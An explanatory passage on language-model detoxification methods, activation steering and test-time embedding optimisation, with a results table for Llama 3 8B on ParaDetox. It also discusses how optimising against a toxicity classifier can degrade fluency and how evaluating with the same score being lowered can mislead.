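Wang and colleagues also varied the number of heads and the strength of the shift. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with non-toxic rewrites by people. Fluency is GPT-4o-mini's rating on a three-point scale:

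| Heads | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the text has almost no toxicity but has lost most of its fluency. This looks a lot like over-optimisation, although no policy was maximising a reward. A developer who chose the settings by Detoxify's score alone would pick the worst text in the table.

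In a small check, two people rated outputs without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity was 0.240 for the original model and 0.184 for Wang and colleagues' method at moderate settings. Even if the raters read 60 texts from each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07, so a gap of 0.056 could easily be due to chance.

Steering can also work from outside the model. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. They add small random changes to the embeddings, let the model write a continuation for each version, and record how the toxicity score changes. Averaging these results gives an estimate of which direction lowers the score:

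g = average of [(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] × U

One method applies random changes to the embeddings, scores the toxicity of the resulting continuations, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats this, usually fewer than four times, keeping the adjusted embeddings close to the originals and stopping as soon as the score drops below 0.5. Because the language model's weights stay the same, the model can't gradually learn the classifier's weaknesses from one prompt to the next.

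For each prompt, however, the method searches for text that gets a better score, and it doesn't change a hateful continuation that already scores below 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias found that it reduced toxicity across the models they tested, usually with a better balance between toxicity and fluency than other methods. They measured toxicity with Perspective, which they also give as an example of the score to be lowered. If they used Perspective for both purposes, the method was again evaluated with the same score it was meant to lower.
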